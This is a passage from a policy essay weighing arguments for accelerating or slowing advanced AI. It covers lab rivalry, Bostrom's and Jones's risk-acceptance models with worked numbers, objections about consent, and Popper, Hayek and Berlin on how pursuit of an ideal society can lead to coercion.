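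The best objection is that a delay postpones the benefits, while an existential catastrophe would destroy them and everything else. Which matters more depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whose lives count. Andreessen's description of preventable deaths as "a form of murder" doesn't help with the comparison, because a developer who rushed out a lethal system would also be a murderer by that standard. Meyer asks whether anyone wants to slow AI in medicine. A slowdown could exempt specialised medical tools, but forecasts of the fastest cures depend on general systems that can do a scientist's whole job.

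Others argue that nobody has a choice because technocapitalism can't be stopped, a common claim in e/acc. If this were literally true, nobody would need to write manifestos against people who want to slow it down. Andreessen himself blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power. The technology worked and people badly wanted it, but the United States had about a hundred reactors in 2000, when President Nixon had wanted a thousand.

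A more modest version of the argument that powerful AI is inevitable is plausible. If the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and computers keep getting cheaper, somebody will probably build it eventually. But that could happen next year or in 2050, and the extra years might be enough to learn how to control it.

### If we don't, someone else will

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Andreessen warns that democracies with weak technology lose to autocracies, and many people who dislike his manifesto agree.

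Suppose two countries can each race or slow down. If each most wants to race while the other slows down, racing is the better choice whatever the other does, so both race even if both would be safer slowing down together. But if each most wants both to slow down, it races only because it fears the other will, and a reliable way to check what the other is doing might be enough to stop the race.

Which of these situations the world is in depends partly on what the countries fear. Coming first is a real advantage if the danger is that a rival will use AI as a weapon, but if the danger is that nobody can control the AI, winning the race only brings the disaster slightly sooner. This is the best objection to the argument, although it will only persuade governments that believe AI could escape control.

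Leaders of AI companies now say they would prefer to slow down together. Amodei published his September essay three days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs set aside years of feuding in nine hours. However, none of the four is Chinese, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) described a split in the wider industry within days.

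In a more cautious version of the rivalry argument, careful developers have to be in front. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, but only if it is at the frontier, where others have to take notice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes nine decisions that lost Anthropic money or time, which Amodei listed when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI challenged him. For instance, the company had its Mythos models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay used up much of a several-month lead. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

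Those four months are evidence of restraint. They also show how little time a lead can give a company, since a competitor came close in one dangerous skill within about eight months. The strategy also gives a careful company a reason to do whatever keeps it ahead, including things it would otherwise avoid.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* made roughly this complaint. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised it in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories noted that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", concluded that it is "not a safe AI company", and accused it of trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February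 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories include both Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. They disagree about almost everything to do with how fast AI should be built, but neither wants one company to decide that its own dominance is good for everyone. An accelerationist who trusts competition has as much reason to object to that as someone who fears extinction.

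The dropped pledge matters most for judging Amodei's strategy. A company that promises to stop on its own if things become too dangerous gives up some competitive advantage, while one that won't stop unless others do is acting like any other competitor in a race. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but then its influence on everyone else has to justify the racing. The September agreement is some evidence of that influence, though agreeing with an essay requires little of those who agree.

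Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed the statement, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Both points seem right, since being better than the competition is a low standard if all the competitors are unsafe.

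### Learning by release, and rules that stay too long

Some developers argue that they can only make AI safe by releasing it, because it is hard to predict before release how millions of people will misuse a chatbot. OpenAI has long defended releasing models in stages so that society can adapt and engineers can fix what goes wrong.

This works well when the failures are small enough to survive. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes, but each crash destroyed only one aeroplane. Learning from a release also takes time. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months. If he was even roughly right, developers would have time for few rounds of release and repair before the stakes became very high. The argument supports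 releasing models gradually, which a developer can do while building them slowly. Anthropic released its Mythos models gradually, for example, by letting a small group of partners use them for cyber defence before June.

Accelerationists also worry that restrictions will outlast their purpose. An agency that exists to prevent accidents gets little credit for the inventions it allows and a lot of blame for the disasters it fails to prevent, so it tends to be cautious. Established companies may come to like rules that keep out new competitors. Andreessen's example is again nuclear power, where he thinks decades of excessive caution did enormous damage. A rule can do harm for fifty years without leading to tyranny, though some critics predict that AI safety rules will lead to it.

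Restrictions don't always last, though. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments in genetic engineering, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US government relaxed its rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. Legislators can also write an expiry date into a law. They can still renew a bad law out of habit, but someone would have to defend it again. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is harder to undo than most laws.

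### Speeding up the defences

Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks he neglects the question of which technologies to develop. Some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and some protect people from the rest. Buterin thinks people have to choose the right ones deliberately, because the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to them. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

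Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He divides them into large-scale physical defence, biological defence, cybersecurity, and defence against false information. Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean the air, for example, would protect people from both natural and engineered epidemics, and would be hard to use in an attack. If defences like these were good enough, a society could allow more freedom to experiment, because a single mistake or malicious person would do less damage.

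This compromise is attractive because it gives useful work to people who want to build and avoids making one powerful body responsible for everyone's safety. Buterin once asked his social media followers whether they would rather delay a dangerous technology for ten years or give someone a monopoly over it, and on every platform they overwhelmingly chose the delay. Followers of a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust monopolies more than most people do, but their answer suggests that fear of concentrated power can outweigh impatience.

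Favouring defensive technologies is difficult because many tools help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, so it matters that Anthropic's cyber-defence partners got Mythos early. Somebody also has to judge which technologies are defensive, and Andreessen would reasonably ask how they know. Above all, better locks and vaccines may not protect people much against an AI far more capable than they are. Buterin himself treats AI as different from other technologies and worth unusual care.

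### Should AI replace people?

A small minority of accelerationists would accept a future without humans. Verdon's *Notes* declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. He expects consciousness will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and he compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun orbits the Earth.

Part of what Verdon would count as posthuman is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who consent to being moved into machines, which is very different from letting machines displace them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* says they would be happy to live as an upload, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer.

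Whether AI successors would have experiences matters a lot to anyone who might welcome them. Verdon says there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. The same commenter identifies this as a central point of disagreement. Nobody has shown that consciousness is an advantage in running a company or winning a war, so Verdon's claim takes a lot on trust. If consciousness isn't an advantage, competition could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing.

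Even if the successors were conscious and happy, that wouldn't justify harming people alive now. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and do better, but that doesn't entitle the children to hasten their parents' deaths. Andreessen doesn't hold the successor view. He insists that technology serves people, and he wants there to be many billions more people.

### How much of this has reached Washington?

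Accelerationists have good access to the US government. Andreessen is an official adviser to the White House, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. The Chinese scholar Lu Zhoulai (2026) argued in a speech that right-wing accelerationism had fully merged with state power in President Trump's second term. His main evidence was Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lu also thinks this acceleration will concentrate wealth so much that it may bring capitalism down, as left-wing accelerationists once hoped.

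"Fully merged" is too strong for late 2026, because Trump keeps changing his emphasis. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a government task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

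These remarks are easier to reconcile if rivalry with China is the argument that matters most to him. Guardrails are then acceptable when they slow development only a little, and a country that believed it could check on its rival might accept stricter ones. He shows no sign in these remarks of relying on e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, Transformer reported. Many legislators are clearly not accelerationists, since each proposal would let the government block dangerous models and none would override stronger state laws. But none had become law. Apart from state rules such as California's SB 53, companies could still largely choose how fast to build AI, which is most of what accelerationists are asking for.

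## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

The risk of catastrophe that people should accept to avoid the deaths that delay causes depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count, while on an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist in the future count too. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Deep Utopia*, has analyzed both views in papers 23 years apart, and the two views lead to very different advice.

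### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If people settled it and each star supported ten billion of them, about 10²³ people could live there at once. Each century of delay would therefore mean the loss of about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ a second.

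He then argues from these numbers that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny share of what is possible. If the settled future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from one extra percentage point of risk that it never happens. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Nobody is proposing a pause nearly that long. On an impersonal view, then, hardly any risk is worth taking to save a few years, provided that waiting lowers the risk. The argument doesn't support giving up advanced technology for good, because that would also waste nearly all of the future.

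In a short passage near the end of the 2003 paper, which is mainly about something else, Bostrom asks what follows if only existing people matter. If none of them will live long enough to enjoy this future, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That is a huge disaster, but he puts it in the same range as poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, perhaps because someone learns to halt ageing, speed becomes important, because anyone who dies before this future arrives misses it.

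### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops that passage into a full model. He objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. The paper takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

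The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (world life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with a constant yearly death rate *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so 0.07% gives about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

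Call the probability of failure *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for a change in how good life is. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be the yearly death rate and the quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ the same after a successful launch. A person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. The second is larger if

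*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Suppose superintelligence does nothing about ageing and adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If superintelligence also makes life twice as good, the limit rises to 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats the 1,390th year of a life as worth as much as the 30th. On that assumption, a person should be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Bostrom doesn't think many people would accept that bet, even with a small bonus, and his later models take this into account.

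### When is it worth waiting?

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. An average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so a person who waits a year has about that chance of missing the launch. Missing it is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk and gives up 2.5% of the 50% chance of success, or about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would then remove about two points and give up about two, so launching makes sense.

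The table gives the best waiting times under a range of assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives much more detail. The first two columns of results use the basic model. The third counts each year as worth 3% less than the one before. The last keeps this discount, doubles the quality of life after launch, and gives each extra year of life less value than the previous one.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 50%, with discounting | 50%, all adjustments |
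|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 11.3 months |

Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. Slow research reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die during the wait, while fast research soon makes the risk so small that waiting longer gains little. Long waits are best when research speed is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is extreme. In the basic model, with a 99% risk and no safety progress, it is best never to launch.

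Discounting greatly lowers the acceptable risk because most of the benefit is centuries away. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. With no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%, so "launch now" becomes "never launch" in the top row. If life after launch is twice as good, this reverses, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

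Launching after the best waiting time can still be dangerous. With all the adjustments, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch has a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk halved each year, the chance would be 4%.

### Fast, then a short pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects rapid progress that soon slows. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year or less after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two faster periods. That pause would roughly halve the risk, so a 50% risk would still be about 26% at launch.

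Now suppose the technology is five years away, and safety research would cut the risk by 5% a year until then. If it were possible, getting the system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years would be better than waiting, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The same research reduces the risk more once the system exists.

Safety tests can improve on a fixed launch date, since developers can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In the five-year scenario, if nobody knows the starting risk, imperfect tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

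The advice to hurry first depends heavily on somebody being able to stop later. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, much less than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to agree, and he lists many ways that could go wrong, such as the work moving to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban becoming permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they also count against racing to the point where a pause becomes essential. He says the models don't imply any particular policy.

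The best pause is also longer if medicine improves first. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before launch, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the first scenario, because far fewer people would die during the wait. Amodei's virtual biologist might achieve some of this without being superintelligent, so the more of his medical forecast comes true, the weaker the case for hurrying to superintelligence. One reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely such advances are. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

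People who agree on all the odds can still want different launch dates. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the basic model's reasoning, someone who expects to live ten more years does best to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live seventy more does best to wait about 14 years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. That seems right if they would share in the benefits, which the model assumes.

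### Growth alone justifies little

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a different method and gets a wide range of answers. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He made up these numbers to show how the trade-off works. Each extra year of running the AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance that everyone loses the rest of their life. The gamble is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption.

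In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have less use for another purchase and more reason to stay alive. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth half as much, and every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth only a quarter as much, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

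With γ at 1, a year of life isn't worth ten times consumption until people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years of 10% growth, with a cumulative 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after about two and a half years and a 2% risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk, people should start only if a year of life were worth less than five times consumption. It is already worth six, so for all three values of γ the best choice would be not to start.

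A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, as in Bostrom's work. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is a future with 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate.

| What AI provides | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

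Surprisingly, the middle row shows that if γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify barely more risk than 10% growth does. This is because people are already fairly close to the most wellbeing they can get from consumption. In slides on the same subject, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. The benefit of longer life isn't limited in the same way in his model. It treats death from cancer and death caused by AI as equally bad, so a lower risk of cancer can directly offset a higher risk from AI.

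Economists have good reason to prefer the higher values of γ. With γ at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. If he is right, the abundance that Musk and Andreessen promise does very little to justify a dangerous launch. The case for one then depends almost entirely on the medical promises, which are the ones that laboratory work and clinical trials are most likely to delay. However, the calculation starts from American living standards, and someone who can't afford enough food would gain much more from growth.

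Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. In his example, the same number of people are born each year, AI would double their lifespans, and future lives count as much as present ones. A risk of up to 50% is then worth taking. But the only alternative in this example is never to use AI, which would leave every later generation with lives half as long as AI would allow. If waiting could make AI safer, concern for those generations would favour waiting, and Jones accepts that delay may then be best. The two results are compatible because future people have a strong interest in someone eventually building safe AI but very little interest in its arriving a few years sooner.

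People who accept a risk still have reason to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Because some safety spending would fail, Jones runs simulations with many assumptions about how effective it is. In most of them, the best choice is to spend at least 1% of national output every year, and the average is over 8%. For the United States, 1% would be nearly $300 billion a year. These estimates count only the lives of people alive today, so even an entirely selfish generation should want far more safety research than a casual reading of Bostrom's 97% might suggest.

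### Future people and other things people care about

Many readers objected that Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to act on the results.

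One reader tested how much the omission matters by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6% instead of 19%, and people who made the sacrifice could still expect about 1,000 years of life. This is the most damaging objection, because a modest concern for future generations is enough to overturn the advice to hurry, without anyone having to care about trillions of people in distant galaxies.

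Another reader doubted that people have even that much concern, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. But people can prefer those alive now and still give some weight to those who come later, and many parents already give up more than 10% of what they have for their children.

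The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the logic of the simplest model, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. If anything, that would be better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both answers are reasonable, but the first implies that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

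Another reader, Jan Kulveit, objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He also said that AI could explain the world better, and that most people already rely on devices they don't understand. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't done. That wish may well be the strongest of the three, since someone who would risk their own life for another thousand years might still refuse to risk human extinction.

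### Does everything depend on 1,400 years?

A critic complained that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million or a billion years instead of 1,400. In the basic model, either figure would push the acceptable risk close to 100%. Bostrom admitted that he picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous.

The exact life expectancy makes much less difference once future years are discounted. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk is about 44% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and about 45% for a billion. Bostrom is therefore right that his fuller models don't depend on the exact figure, but they do depend on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk at the same discount rate would be about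 15%, and diminishing returns to extra years would reduce it further.

The cure would also have to reach nearly everyone. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got their 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between old and young, rich and poor, but not who would get the treatment. His models also leave out any outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Several readers thought such an outcome quite likely, and including it would lower the acceptable risk.

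### Has anyone agreed to the operation?

Surgery patients choose whether to accept the risk of an operation, but launching superintelligence would impose its risk on everyone, including people who had refused. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks most people would reject out of hand an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He considers it a form of paternalism to launch anyway because the calculation shows that they would benefit.

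He asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. A majority can't consent on behalf of those who refuse, but it would have a much better claim to decide than the board of an AI company. Refusing to launch also affects people without their consent. An 85-year-old who would happily take the gamble will probably die if others decide to wait 20 years.

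Bostrom comes closest to replying in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he agrees that the patient presumably makes the final decision. He says an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision, whoever ought to make it. He also expects that the actual decision process won't be the most legitimate one possible, so he prefers to ask how different people might want to influence it. This answers the charge that he wants experts to decide for everyone, but it doesn't explain how eight billion people could refuse the risk.

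Häggström suspects that the paper's caveats will protect Bostrom from criticism while readers take away only the message to hurry. When Kulveit made a similar prediction, Bostrom called it plausible and said that he has no talent for staying on message. Häggström particularly worries that Amodei will read the paper and feel encouraged. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which is some evidence against that fear.

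Polls are the best available evidence of what people would say, and most Americans want slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) also found that eight in ten think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) breaks down the responses on pace: 64% said too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slow. About half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Concern about the pace was common in both parties.

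Only 8% of Americans polled want AI to develop faster, so accelerationists can't easily claim popular support. But the poll didn't ask respondents to weigh a risk of extinction against a cure for ageing, which is the gamble Bostrom describes. Many may have been thinking of their jobs, since about as many wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population and are richer than most of it, and on both Bostrom's reasoning and Jones's, poorer people have more to gain from taking the risk. A pollster could describe the gamble to people in many countries, including what might go wrong, and ask whether they would take it. This would cost very little compared with a training run, though it would fall far short of informed consent.

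## Why might the pursuit of an ideal society lead to force?

If a large enough benefit could justify exposing people to a risk they have refused, it might also justify forcing them to cooperate. Several twentieth-century thinkers argued that the pursuit of an ideal society tends to lead to force. They gave different reasons, and each relied on a premise that a utopian could reject.

### When people disagree about the ideal

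Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, a talk he gave in Brussels in 1947, begins with reasoning that he thinks many people accept. An action is rational if it is a good way to reach some end. So before rational politicians do anything, they should work out what the best possible state would be like and plan a route to it. Popper calls this approach utopianism, and he argues that it leads to violence in roughly the following way:

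1. Science can't choose between ends. Physics can tell people how to make a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether they should.
2. Argument therefore won't always settle disagreements about the ideal society, which partly resemble disagreements between religions.
3. The plan needs a single, definite aim, so its supporters must win over their rivals or crush them.
4. The plan takes a long time, and people change their minds, especially during great social change. If the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices already made may turn out to have led in the wrong direction.
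5. To keep the aim fixed, the planners have to suppress criticism and, as far as possible, even the memory of rival ideals.

The fourth step is the least obvious and probably the most important. Even if everyone agrees to a project at the start, it could still need force thirty years later, when much of the population is too young to have agreed to it.

Popper makes his conclusion slightly easier to reach by counting propaganda as a form of violence. If propaganda doesn't count, he has shown only that the planners need some way to keep people's opinions from changing, and they might use relentless advertising rather than prison.

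Believers in an ideal society can most easily reject the idea that their aim has to be final. Someone can work towards a society without poverty, leave open what else it would be like, and change course as they learn more. Popper does not object to this. leontrolski's *popper reality* reproduces a passage in which Popper allows that a piecemeal reformer may or may not have a blueprint of society in mind. He objects to making every political decision serve the blueprint.

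Popper would rather have governments fight particular evils directly, such as by guaranteeing a minimum income or building hospitals, because people agree more readily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal. He also forbids sacrificing one generation for later ones, however many would benefit, and says that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken literally, that last rule would stop a town from building a playground if the noise made one neighbour miserable. His piecemeal approach still allows for ambitious goals. He points out that people have achieved many ideals that others once declared impossible, and he hopes for an international police force.

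Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) reaches a similar conclusion from economics, without assuming that the planners are fanatics. Planning a whole economy means ranking everyone's needs against everyone else's, which would require what Hayek calls "a complete ethical code", and no society has one. People may agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on what it should achieve. Hayek compares them to people who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go.

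Suppose a parliament has 100 members. Forty want a plan that puts housing first, 35 want one that favours hospitals, and 25 want railways, and each group would rather have no plan than another group's. All 100 support planning, but every plan loses the vote. Parliament can't assemble a plan clause by clause, because the parts have to fit together. Hayek expects the public to lose patience with parliament and hand the decision to experts, and then perhaps to a single leader who can get things done. Whoever takes over must decide whose needs come first. People who disagree have no alternative, because the same authority controls all production.

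Planners in Hayek's time often promised to control only economic matters. He thought the promise was worthless, because nearly everything people want depends on economic means. A government that controls foreign currency, for example, can decide who travels and who reads foreign books.

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, which Andreessen borrowed, gives a second reason why planning can lead to command. His *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes how, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing or caring why. A planner without prices would have to find out who could spare some tin and then order them to give it up.

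*The Road to Serfdom* is weakest on how much planning it takes to produce this result. Hayek wrote that by 1928 German authorities directly controlled 53% of national income and, through it, almost all of the country's economic life. French government spending has been above half of national income for most of the past thirty years, and France still holds free elections. Hayek could reply that much of this money pays for pensions, which people spend as they like. That reply is reasonable, but it limits his warning to governments that direct what people produce and where they work. A socialist who wants generous benefits and public hospitals, and is happy to leave control of most production divided among many people, can accept Hayek's argument without giving up those goals.

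### When any price seems fair

According to the Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that faith in a "final solution", in which all human aims fit together, had often led to atrocities. He also thought that no such solution could exist, even in principle. People want both liberty and equality, or both justice and mercy, and they often have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

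In a late text reprinted by The Great Ideas (2022), Berlin describes how a believer in a perfect society reasons. If such a society is within reach, "no price can be too high" for it. The believer also thinks its truths are simple, so anyone who still resists after hearing them must be stupid or malevolent. Tarnmoor's *Beware of the Passionate Idealist* (2014) quotes Berlin's conclusion that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion", and then to bloodshed that continues without producing the ideal society.

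The pursuit of an ideal society doesn't always lead to force. Pacifist churches such as the Mennonites have been sure of the truth for centuries without forcing it on their neighbours, because they believe a forced conversion isn't worth having. A utopian whose ideal requires people to choose it freely can reject force for the same reason. But religion doesn't reliably prevent coercion. Popper recalls that persecutors burned many people alive in the sincere hope of saving their souls.

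Someone can believe that values conflict and still be intolerant. A ruler might reason that somebody has to choose between order and liberty, and that he may as well be the one to do it. Berlin preferred bargaining and compromise, though he admitted that idealistic young people would find this tame.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that utopians can justify violence by weighing it against an infinite good. Kling's *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies* quotes him asking how much violence people may use to reach a world that will be "infinitely good forever". Pinker gives the utopian's answer in a passage from *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, quoted in Daughter Number Three's *Making the World Better Without Utopia* (2011): "A few million seems like a pretty good bargain."

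The calculation compares the harm with the expected gain. Let *V* be the value of the ideal society, *C* the harm that the violence does, and *p* the amount by which violence raises the chance of reaching the ideal. The violence then seems justified if

*p* × *V* > *C*

If *V* is infinite, any positive *p* is enough. But an infinite *V* also makes the calculation useless for choosing between options, because every option with some chance of bringing about a utopia has infinite expected value. Those options include peaceful persuasion, and killing the utopians if that might clear the way for a better utopia.

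A very large finite value for the ideal society is more dangerous than an infinite one because people can use it to calculate a definite answer. Suppose the ideal is worth ten billion good lives and the violence would kill one million people. The calculation would then justify the violence if it raised the chance of success by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and people who already want to use violence will probably overestimate it.

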